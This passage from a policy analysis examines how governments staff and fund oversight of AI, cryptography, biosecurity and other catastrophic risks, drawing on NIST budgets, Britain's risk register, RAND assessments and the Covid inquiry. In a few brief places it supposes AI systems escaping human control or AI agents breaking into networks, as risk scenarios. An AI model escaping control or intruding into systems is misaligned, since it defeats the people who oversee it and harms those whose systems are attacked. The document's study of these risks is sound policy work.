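|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
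| AI | 81 | 93 | 127 | 51 | 56 | 73 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 216 | 199 | 199 | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| Biotechnology | 163 | 150 | 150 | 41 | 57 | 38 |
| Quantum technology | 141 | 130 | 130 | 62 | 90 | 62 |
| Fundamental and applied measurement | 982 | 886 | 886 | 310 | 253 | 204 |
| All laboratory programs | 2,675 | 2,450 | 2,484 | 857 | 844 | 729 |

Between 2025 and 2026, AI gained 12 positions, while every other laboratory program lost between 7% and 12% of its positions, 237 in all. Even if all 12 new AI positions came from other programs, they would account for only about 5% of those losses. Cybersecurity lost 17 positions, or 8%, which was slightly less than the other programs as a group, so its loss is not a clear sign that AI took positions from it.

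In 2026, money at NIST moved from basic measurement research to emerging technologies. Funding for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology rose by $49 million, while funding for fundamental and applied measurement, which includes work on forensic tests and building systems, fell by $57 million. This followed NIST's plan to protect its priorities, including cybersecurity, and spread the cuts over its other work. But AI got only $5 million of the increase, and cybersecurity funding stayed the same.

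The White House's request for 2027 favors AI more clearly. AI would gain 34 positions and $16 million. After inflation, funding would fall by 5% for cybersecurity, 32% for quantum technology and 35% for biotechnology. But the cuts to all the other laboratory programs would total $145 million, nine times AI's increase, so most of that money would leave the laboratories.

The same caution applies to the rest of the government. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) described the budget request as shifting money from cybersecurity and standards while boosting AI. The cybersecurity agency CISA, already short-staffed after the 2025 cuts, would lose $707 million, according to MeriTalk. The White House repeated its complaint about censorship and did not say the money was needed for AI.

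Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The House version would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested. It would also keep a $175 million manufacturing program that the White House wanted to end, and add $275 million for members' own projects. House members who had resisted the deepest cuts to health agencies did much less for NIST's scientists.

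The biotechnology cut would come at a bad time for biosecurity, because NIST now has to verify the software that screens DNA orders. Its biotechnology program works mostly on measurements for medicines and manufacturing, so the cut would not necessarily reduce its work on screening. But NIST would have a harder time finding biologists to help verify the software.

### Lost staff and slower checks

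By early 2026, NIST had lost more than 700 positions in about a year, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That count probably understates how much expertise the agency lost. The laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption had lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, said the losses were forcing "a very focused discussion on prioritization". Emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would come first, but he did not say which work would be postponed. A smaller staff has to postpone something, so some work can be displaced even if no money is moved away from it.

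The laboratory checks that commercial products use cryptography correctly before federal agencies buy them. Its 30 most recent checks had taken an average of 348 days. The backlog had shrunk from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but the program's manager, David Hawes, said this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff. A count of finished checks would therefore show the improvement but not the delay that the departures caused.

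### The AI testing center

In the fall of 2026, the government renamed its AI testing center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center gets about $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The 2027 budget request would raise this to about $27 million. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

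Besides its money problems, the center had trouble keeping a director. In April, the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the center's acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its test results. NIST had told Congress that the center would publish four test reports in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it, which suggests that NIST did not expect publication to stop.

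In October the White House also planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers hoped this would bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared political interference with its findings. Because both bodies competing for these experts worked on AI, a study limited to transfers between AI and biosecurity would miss this competition.

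NIST's plan for the 34 new positions includes 14 AI researchers, research engineers and evaluators, two "senior cyber offense specialists" and two physical scientists. None of the job titles mentions biology, although the center is supposed to test AI models for biological dangers. The center may already employ biologists or borrow them from elsewhere in government. NIST also assumed in the plan that it would lose a quarter of the new staff's working time in the first year to hiring delays.

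### The cryptography findings of late 2026

The weaknesses that AI found in cryptography tested how quickly governments could bring experts together. Different people assessed the two separate sets of findings.

Anthropic published the first set of results on November 30. They concerned lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and underlies two of NIST's "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers on November 16. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared two weeks later, on the day of publication. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

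The panel found that the computation needed for the new attack grows much more slowly with key length than cryptographers had expected. At the key lengths in NIST's standards, however, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. It also needs a large quantum computer. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

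The second set of findings concerns weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the details are secret. Anthropic says that it and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately and promptly told the US government. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about systems "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The AI testing center did not join the statement.

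Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on December 3 that it was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

Neither government has said how long the assessment took. Sources cited in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said that Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research by October and Google by November, both at the NSA's request. The NSA therefore probably knew of serious findings at least a month before the December warning. Some of that time went to deciding with the companies what to disclose, so the mathematical work may have taken less time.

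In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticized the division of labor between NIST and the NSA. NIST is responsible for civilian standards, but its short statement named no vulnerable algorithm and did not seem to address the secret findings. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, supplied most of the technical information. Outside experts then spent their time guessing what the discovery was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common way of securing websites.

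The criticism of NIST for its silence is fair, but secrecy may explain that silence better than a lack of staff does. Even with ten more cryptographers, NIST could not have published what the NSA had classified.

Governments could respond quickly partly because specialists had done the slow work years earlier. NIST began its search for post-quantum standards in 2016 and finished the first ones in 2024, through a pandemic and the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. This progress supports the prediction that an established policy subsystem keeps working while leaders attend to other things.

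The follow-up will put more strain on NIST's remaining staff. CIRG wants NIST to standardize more kinds of cryptography. According to Soghoian, NIST also plans to set earlier dates for retiring vulnerable standards, so agencies will want new products sooner. At an average of 348 days per check, a product that entered the process in early December 2026 would be ready in mid-November 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

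So far there is no public sign that the findings took people away from biosecurity or AI testing. They increased attention to cryptography because AI had found the weaknesses, which is a clear case of linkage. But the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. This would shrink an already small group of experts, since few people know both AI and cryptography well and also hold a clearance.

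### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain created its AI testing body in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. ABC News reported that the American center's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would be roughly $80 million. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

The institute has separate teams for chemical and biological dangers, for cyberattacks, and for AI systems that escape human control. All of them need engineers who can run a model through thousands of tests, and they can use the same software, Inspect, which the institute released publicly in 2024. The teams cannot so easily share the experts who judge the results, because deciding whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a virus takes a biologist rather than a cybersecurity expert.

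The institute does not seem to have grown by taking many staff from other British agencies. Several of its early research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defense laboratory, which must take some of their experts' time, but neither has published how much. The institute probably shares its engineers across risks and borrows a modest amount of specialist judgment from older bodies.

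The National Cyber Security Centre spoke for Britain during the cryptography episode. An AI institute with a cyber team can test whether a model is good at hacking, but the country still needs cryptographers outside it to decide how to respond to a broken cipher.

### Capacity in the states

US states differ widely in their resources, so comparing them should help show whether capacity affects AI legislation. In Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, legislators in better-resourced legislatures were much more likely to engage with information about AI. This shows that capacity helps with the first step, learning about AI.

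The link between a legislature's staff and time and its ability to pass AI laws is less clear. California and New York, which both have full-time legislatures with large staffs, enacted laws in 2025 on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. But Utah's legislature, which meets for 45 days a year, passed a law in 2024 that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Texas passed a broader AI law in 2025, although its legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. Part-time legislatures can pass AI laws, though they may find a simple disclosure rule easier to write than rules for testing advanced models.

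The effect of legislative capacity is also hard to separate from the effects of politics and industry. California has many of the leading AI companies, which gives its legislators more reason to regulate them and easier access to experts. There are only 50 states and few laws on catastrophic risk, so comparing states cannot isolate the effect of staff.

California plans to have independent organizations assess new frontier models, so it can use experts without adding them to the state's payroll. But those organizations will have to recruit from the same small group of people as NIST and the AI companies.

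### Money or people

For AI oversight, people who understand both AI and another field are probably scarcer than money. Oversight costs little by government standards. Congress set aside $663 million in NIST's 2026 budget for members' own projects, enough to fund the AI testing center at its current size for about 60 years.

In 2025, NIST's AI program committed only $38 million of the $51 million it received, or 75%, while its cybersecurity program committed 94% and its biotechnology program 98%. A shortage of qualified people could have caused the gap, but so could the change of administration or a delay in signing contracts. Because some of the AI money was left uncommitted, a larger appropriation would not by itself have produced more testing that year.

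The best evidence that money can buy expertise is Britain's institute, which has about eight times the American center's budget and has attracted many technical staff. Higher salaries would help the American center too, since NIST planned to pay its new AI scientists between $144,000 and $169,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies offer. But extra money does little for a center that loses two directors in a few months, and it cannot quickly train a virologist to test AI models.

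No government budget breaks down staff by their combination of skills, so this conclusion rests on indirect evidence. A better record would list how many staff can assess AI in biology, cybersecurity or cryptography, how long their positions stay vacant, and where they go when they leave, including whether AI offices are hiring them from the agencies responsible for the other risks.

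## Which institutions cope with several risks at once

An institution that deals with several risks has to notice new ones, compare them with existing ones, keep working on these when leaders turn to other matters, and handle a surge of work in an emergency. These demands conflict. For instance, staff kept free for emergencies seem wasteful in years without one.

Much of the evidence comes from audits and public inquiries. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they describe failures in detail but contain little about offices that prevented disasters. But they can often compel officials to testify and hand over internal documents, which academic researchers cannot.

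For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in AI or biotechnology policy in 2019 and 2020. Many in both fields doubted existing government arrangements for handling these risks, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. Nathan and Hyams see this as support for treating catastrophic risks as a single problem of government.

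### Britain's risk register

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies that could seriously harm the country, scored on a common scale. Britain has published one since 2008 as the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on July 14, 2026.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. Experts from inside and outside government challenge it. Officials then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot the scores on a grid. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands: a score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2% to 1%, 3 means 1% to 5%, 4 means 5% to 25%, and 5 means above 25%.

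The same score can mean different things, because officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two years ahead for deliberate attacks. An attack with a 5% chance over two years would get the same likelihood score on the grid as a flood with a 5% chance over five years, even though the attack's chance over five years is about 12% if the danger stays constant.

According to Defence Online (2026), the 2026 edition of the register added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water systems and interference in elections and other democratic processes, and dropped the loss of Russian gas. But several of the additions followed actual events. For example, a new entry on digital failures drew on a worldwide computer outage in July 2024.

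The list has also become very long. According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), it had 38 risks in 2020, when Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, already doubted that it was "much guide to prioritising resources". The 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

The government calls AI a "chronic" risk, meaning one that does gradual damage over years, and assesses it by a different method instead of placing it on the grid as a risk of its own. Departments also have to explain how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies on the main list. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2026) said that the science department's own AI register includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

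This arrangement makes it hard to compare loss of control with a pandemic or a blackout. It also fits recent events poorly. The break-in at Hugging Face, in the same month the register came out, was sudden and needed an immediate response. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10% to 20%. That would score 4 on the British scale, the same as a pandemic from an unknown disease. Other experts would give very different figures, but the government could publish a range.

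The most serious known failure of the British system concerned pandemics, even though official assessments had ranked pandemic flu as the top risk since 2005. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the 2019 assessment included estimates of up to 820,000 deaths from a flu pandemic but only 200 from any other new infectious disease. Officials had planned for these two cases but had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic. By November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths with COVID-19 listed as a cause, far from either estimate.

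Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessment, told the inquiry that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources. Comparing risks takes staff time, so an office that has to assess 95 risks and scenarios will have less time to consider the different ways each could unfold.

Ranking a risk highly also did not ensure that anyone acted on it. A large exercise in 2016 produced 22 lessons about responding to a flu pandemic, but work on 14 of them was still incomplete in June 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

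### When a ranking depends on a guess

An invented example shows why ranking risks is difficult. Risk A is an industrial accident that would kill 10,000 people, and Risk B is a rare pandemic that would kill 5 million. Each risk's expected deaths, the average per year over a very long period, equal its yearly chance multiplied by its death toll.

| | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
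|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Risk B, lowest estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 50 |
| Risk B, highest estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million | 5,000 |

Risk B is half as large as Risk A on the lowest estimate and 50 times as large on the highest. The two are equal if the yearly chance of Risk B is 1 in 50,000, but nobody can reliably tell 1 in 40,000 from 1 in 60,000 for something that has never happened. The House of Lords committee found that real estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for deliberate attacks.

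A grid like Britain's could hide the problem. Risk A has about a 4.9% chance of happening over five years, which scores 3 for likelihood. Risk B has a chance of between 0.005% and 0.5% over the same period, which scores 1 or 2. In the 2023 edition, anything that killed more than 1,000 people got the top impact score of 5, so both risks would get that score. Risk A would look more serious than Risk B even if Risk B were expected to kill 50 times as many people. The Lords committee criticized this kind of bias against unlikely but severe risks.

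Multiplying likelihood by impact can also mislead when the two figures describe different events. In 2018, health officials told a new minister that the yearly chance of a flu pandemic was 3% and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying them gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. But the 3% came from the three flu pandemics of the 20th century, none of which killed close to 750,000 people in Britain, so the chance of the worst case was probably well below 3%.

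Money should go where it reduces risk most, so even a correct ranking of risks by size would not settle how to spend it. Suppose $20 million would halve the chance of Risk A, preventing 50 expected deaths a year, but would reduce the chance of Risk B by only 0.5%, preventing between 0.25 and 25. The money would be better spent on Risk A even if Risk B were by far the larger risk.

If $20 million could instead pay for a vaccine program that cut deaths from Risk B by 10%, the program would prevent between 5 and 500 expected deaths a year. The best choice would then depend on the uncertain estimate, so a study that narrowed the range could be worth paying for first.

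Measuring risks by expected deaths also means counting one disaster that kills 5 million people as equal to 500 disasters that kill 10,000 each. Many people would consider the single disaster worse, because it could destroy the hospitals and government that a country needs to recover.

Officials can avoid part of the problem of ranking risks by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts or overcrowded hospitals. Britain keeps stockpiles and expert teams for this purpose. Such plans help once an emergency begins, whatever its cause, but they do much less to prevent one. For example, a backup generator is useful after a storm or a cyberattack but does not help anyone screen DNA orders.

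### American assessments

The US Department of Homeland Security asked the research organization RAND for a way to compare the risks it handles. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) covered 28 threats and hazards, from hurricanes and biological attacks to counterfeit goods. The researchers measured deaths both as a yearly average and as the largest number in a single episode, and they recorded how precise each estimate was. In the invented example, officials would see that Risk B could kill 5 million people at once even if its yearly average were below Risk A's.

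The list, which did not include AI, was limited to threats that the department already had a leading or major supporting role in reducing. That rule makes sense for a department planning its own work, but it is a poor way to notice new risks, because often no one is responsible for them. Another rule left out anything that mainly makes other hazards worse, such as climate change.

Congress addressed several risks together in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of the annual defense bill, according to the U.S. Code. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult experts on severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies. It also requires the government to expand federal emergency plans to cover how to keep people safe and healthy after a catastrophe.

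RAND also carried out the assessment under the 2022 law. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares six threats. The table gives its findings on likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet causing global devastation | About once in 10 million years | Records of past impacts and observations of space |
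| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on timing and global effects |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Global warming above 4°C | Under 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | Human behavior raises it | Strong that natural outbreaks will increase, little on accidents or engineered diseases |
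| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The researchers recommended detailed plans where the evidence was good enough, research where it was not, and plans that officials could adapt where research could not remove the uncertainty. They did not reduce their findings to a single ranking.

This is a sensible response to the problem of Risk B, but it could still favor familiar risks. The evidence on asteroids is better than the evidence on AI, although the researchers expected the risk from asteroids to stay constant or fall over the next decade. If officials waited for equally good evidence on AI, they would have to wait for accidents. The assessment also listed no ways to respond to an AI catastrophe or recover from one, because the forms it could take were too uncertain. Leaving these out now looks too cautious for at least some cases. After July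 2026, governments could plan for AI agents breaking into computer networks, much as they plan for other cyberattacks.

The law requires a new report to Congress only every ten years. That may be often enough for volcanoes, but AI has changed a great deal since 2024. The requirement to consult experts regularly could fill the gap if someone in the department has time to act on their advice.

### Advising legislators

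Members of Congress must judge technical claims from agencies and companies that employ far more experts than Congress does. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give members their own source of technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office had about 200 staff at its largest and published about 750 reports. It usually set out several policy options without recommending one, so members of both parties could use its work.

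The office was good at noticing risks early. It studied computer security and cryptography in the 1980s, and in 1993 it examined the spread of biological weapons. That report estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released upwind of Washington under favorable conditions, could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, a range wide enough to show readers how uncertain the estimate was.

The office's full studies often took more than a year, too long for a bill that was moving quickly. Most began with a request from a committee, so the office had limited freedom to study subjects that no committee cared about.

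After winning both chambers in 1994, Republicans stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment to help cut Congress's own budget. The office closed in September 1995. Supporters of the closure said the office was slow and that other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives also resented its criticism of President Reagan's missile defense program. The office cost only about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so a new appropriation could revive it.

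It is hard to tell how much the closure weakened oversight of technology. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, so Congress lost other expertise at the same time.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, took over some of this work. It began with a trial in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, which grew to more than 100 people. The team writes long assessments and two-page summaries for members of Congress. GAO has about 3,000 staff and can inspect government records, which helps the team respond to urgent requests and check whether programs work.

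GAO cannot make agencies follow its advice, and its recommendations on nanotechnology safety went unused. Nearly all its work comes from laws or congressional requests, so it tends to follow Congress's existing agenda. It depends on yearly appropriations, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress kept it level.

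Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which began as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all legislators. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term issues, and the committee prepares the reply. The committee also studies new technologies and has published reviews of 100 that could greatly change society.

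The Committee for the Future handles few bills, so urgent legislation rarely pushes long-term work off its schedule. But it has little leverage over ministries. It can't threaten to withhold money, as a committee that controls a budget can, so it mostly has to persuade them. Somebody else must still decide which items on a list of 100 technologies, or in a register of 95 risks and scenarios, deserve money.

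### Single-risk and all-hazards offices

Governments also have to decide who is responsible for acting on a risk. They can assign it to a single-risk office, such as the White House pandemic office, which handles one kind of threat, or to an all-hazards office, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles many.

| Test | Single-risk office | All-hazards office |
|---|---|---|
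| Notices new risks | Sees changes in its own field early but may ignore dangers outside it | Has reason to look widely but may lack the experts to understand what it finds |
| Compares risks | Has a motive to present its own risk as the most important | Can weigh risks against one another, though its leaders may favor the one in the news |
| Keeps working when attention moves | Its staff have no other risk to move to, but leaders can cut or empty the whole office | Usually survives, but leaders can move staff away from quiet risks |
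| Responds to a surge | Has the right experts but few of them | Can move many people at once, though most are generalists |

The creation of the Department of Homeland Security tested the all-hazards design on a large scale. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies into one department, which opened in 2003 with about 180,000 employees. FEMA, which had been independent, became part of it.

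The Department of Homeland Security's main purpose was to prevent terrorism, though supporters hoped that a single department would share information and respond to any disaster. Much of its money for local emergency services went to programs aimed at terrorism. The department also moved some of FEMA's work on preparing for disasters to another office, which separated the people who planned with states from those who would respond.

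Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005. The levees protecting New Orleans failed, much of the city flooded, and the storm killed more than a thousand people. Federal help was slow and disorganized, and thousands of people waited for days without enough food or water.

Officials had noticed the risk. A year before Katrina, FEMA had paid for an exercise about a major hurricane striking New Orleans, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up. FEMA also had many vacant jobs when Katrina struck. The department did badly on two of the four tests, because it did not sustain its hurricane work while leaders concentrated on terrorism, and it could not respond fast enough when the storm came.

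FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security only partly explains the failures during Hurricane Katrina. State and city officials were late to evacuate people without cars, the levees had design flaws, and FEMA's director had little experience of disasters. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. Katrina is therefore stronger evidence against letting one hazard dominate an all-hazards office than against all-hazards offices in general.

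In 2006, Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but gave it more protection. The law reunited FEMA's planning and response work and barred the department from permanently diverting its staff and functions to other uses. The department could still lend out FEMA employees as long as the agency could do its job. In 2025 it assigned some of them to immigration enforcement, much as it did with CISA's cybersecurity specialists.

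FEMA's flexibility brings it more work. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* describes how presidents and department heads have called on the agency for more incidents, and larger and more complicated ones, including some outside its usual disaster role. Leaders are likely to turn to an agency that can help with many kinds of problems, even when it is already busy with hurricanes.

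Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union provide unusually direct evidence that work on one risk can displace work on another. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a fairly small all-hazards team at the center of government, handled both pandemic planning and Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving without a deal. In January 2019, the team told ministers that it was "prioritising no deal preparations from now on" and pausing everything except a few essential activities. Northern Ireland paused its pandemic work throughout 2019, and Scotland's pandemic flu board did not meet for more than six months.

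The documents show which work stopped, when and why, while counts of speeches or hearings cannot. It was not unusual for work to be displaced in this way. A senior official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities.

But Operation Yellowhammer explains only part of the missing preparation. The pandemic program was already two years behind schedule, and the inquiry concluded that it would have missed its deadline anyway. Ministers said that planning for Brexit had helped with COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to pandemic work, stockpiled important medicines and learned more about supply chains. The inquiry accepted some of these benefits but found the system under constant strain.

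The best arrangement is probably a mix of specialists permanently assigned to one risk each and generalists who can move between risks in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has something similar on a small scale, with specialist teams and shared engineers. To avoid pulling specialists off their own risk in an emergency, a government has to pay for generalists who are not fully occupied in ordinary years, and budget officials tend to see those posts as the easiest to cut.

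### Four ways to protect attention

**Multi-year money.** A company may need many years to develop a vaccine against anthrax, and the government may be its only large customer. So Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to cover ten years of purchases. But it later moved some of the money to other health programs and returned to yearly funding when the ten years ended.

In 2010, Congress created a public health fund that was to receive $15 billion over its first ten years. Two years later, it cut more than $6 billion from the fund's future money to help pay for other measures. Multi-year funding protects a program from neglect, but not from a later Congress that wants the money for something else. Such funding can also commit money to the danger that frightened people at the time, leaving less for a new one.

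Required reports with regular deadlines make officials look at a risk even when it is out of the news. Gideon Henderson, a government scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that continuous monitoring was not enough, because without a regular deadline nobody has to act.

Officials who are required to report on risks regularly can still miss the deadline or write a report that changes nothing. US law requires the Department of Homeland Security to review homeland security every four years. RAND's 2018 method was meant to help with the next review, but after 2014 the department did not publish another until 2023. In Britain, the government's 2018 strategy on biological security devoted only one of its 48 pages to how to carry it out. Ministers have given Parliament a yearly statement on national resilience since 2023, but the Covid inquiry noted that it came with no plan or deadlines for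 judging progress.

The inquiry recommended fuller reports to each of the UK's legislatures at least every three years. The reports would cover which recommendations the government had accepted, when it would carry them out, and the cost of accepting a risk instead of reducing it. The government would find it harder to meet this requirement with a vague promise, but legislators would still have to read the reports and ask about missed deadlines.

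An expiry date on a law forces legislators to vote again if they want to keep it. This works only if the expiry stops something people need, as it did for the law on sharing information about cyberattacks but not for the nanotechnology program.

A useful program that needs renewal can end because legislators run out of time or a few of them object. For more than a decade, a federal program required chemical plants to guard against terrorists who might steal or release dangerous substances. In July 2023, the House voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the program expired. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost its power to inspect the plants or make them follow security plans. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping existing rules in force for a year after a missed renewal, though legislators would then feel less pressure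 to vote.

Annual defense bills, which Congress treats as must-pass, included both the 2022 law on catastrophic risks and many of the Solarium Commission's cyber proposals. But measures passed this way often require only a study or a plan, as the 2022 law does, and place few duties on companies. Members also have little time to examine each part of a long bill, and a dispute over one part can delay the rest, as in December 2026.

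### Meetings and capacity

Governments often respond to overlapping risks by creating a committee to coordinate agencies. Critics object that these committees take up time in meetings without adding capacity. Suppose ten officials attend a two-hour meeting every week for 46 weeks a year and spend another two hours preparing for each one. This takes 1,840 hours a year, about the working time of one full-time employee. That is a serious loss if these officials are the government's only experts on a risk.

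The Covid inquiry largely supports the critics. It found that the boards overseeing pandemic preparations were "largely ineffective" and that officials produced long plans and guidance instead of building the means to deal with an outbreak. Responsibility was so divided that it was hard to say who had failed. The boards also relied on officials whom their departments could move to Brexit work, so the boards lost staff when other issues became more urgent.

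Leaving each agency to plan on its own does not work well either. Witnesses told the Lords committee that the health department had at least planned for a pandemic, though badly, while some other departments had done almost nothing. A pandemic also closes schools and disrupts food supplies, and a health department cannot plan for those effects by itself. Somebody has to find such gaps and persuade or order the right department to fill them.

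A coordinating body is more likely to be useful if it has its own staff, can settle disputes between agencies, and checks whether they have done the work they agreed to. Control over some money also helps. The American national cyber director lacks it, so he can win an agency's agreement but cannot make it pay for his priorities. A body with none of these powers may still help officials get to know one another before an emergency, but it could do that with a few meetings a year.

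Since the inquiry, the UK government has created a single cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside experts into its risk assessments and designed a national program of exercises. It has also announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centers, which should add laboratories and scientists as well as improve coordination. Defence Online reported that in 2027 Britain will hold its largest home defense exercise in decades, involving ministers and hundreds of officials. Exercises can show whether agencies can work together under pressure, as the 2016 exercise did, but the government had not finished acting on most of the lessons from 2016 when COVID-19 arrived.
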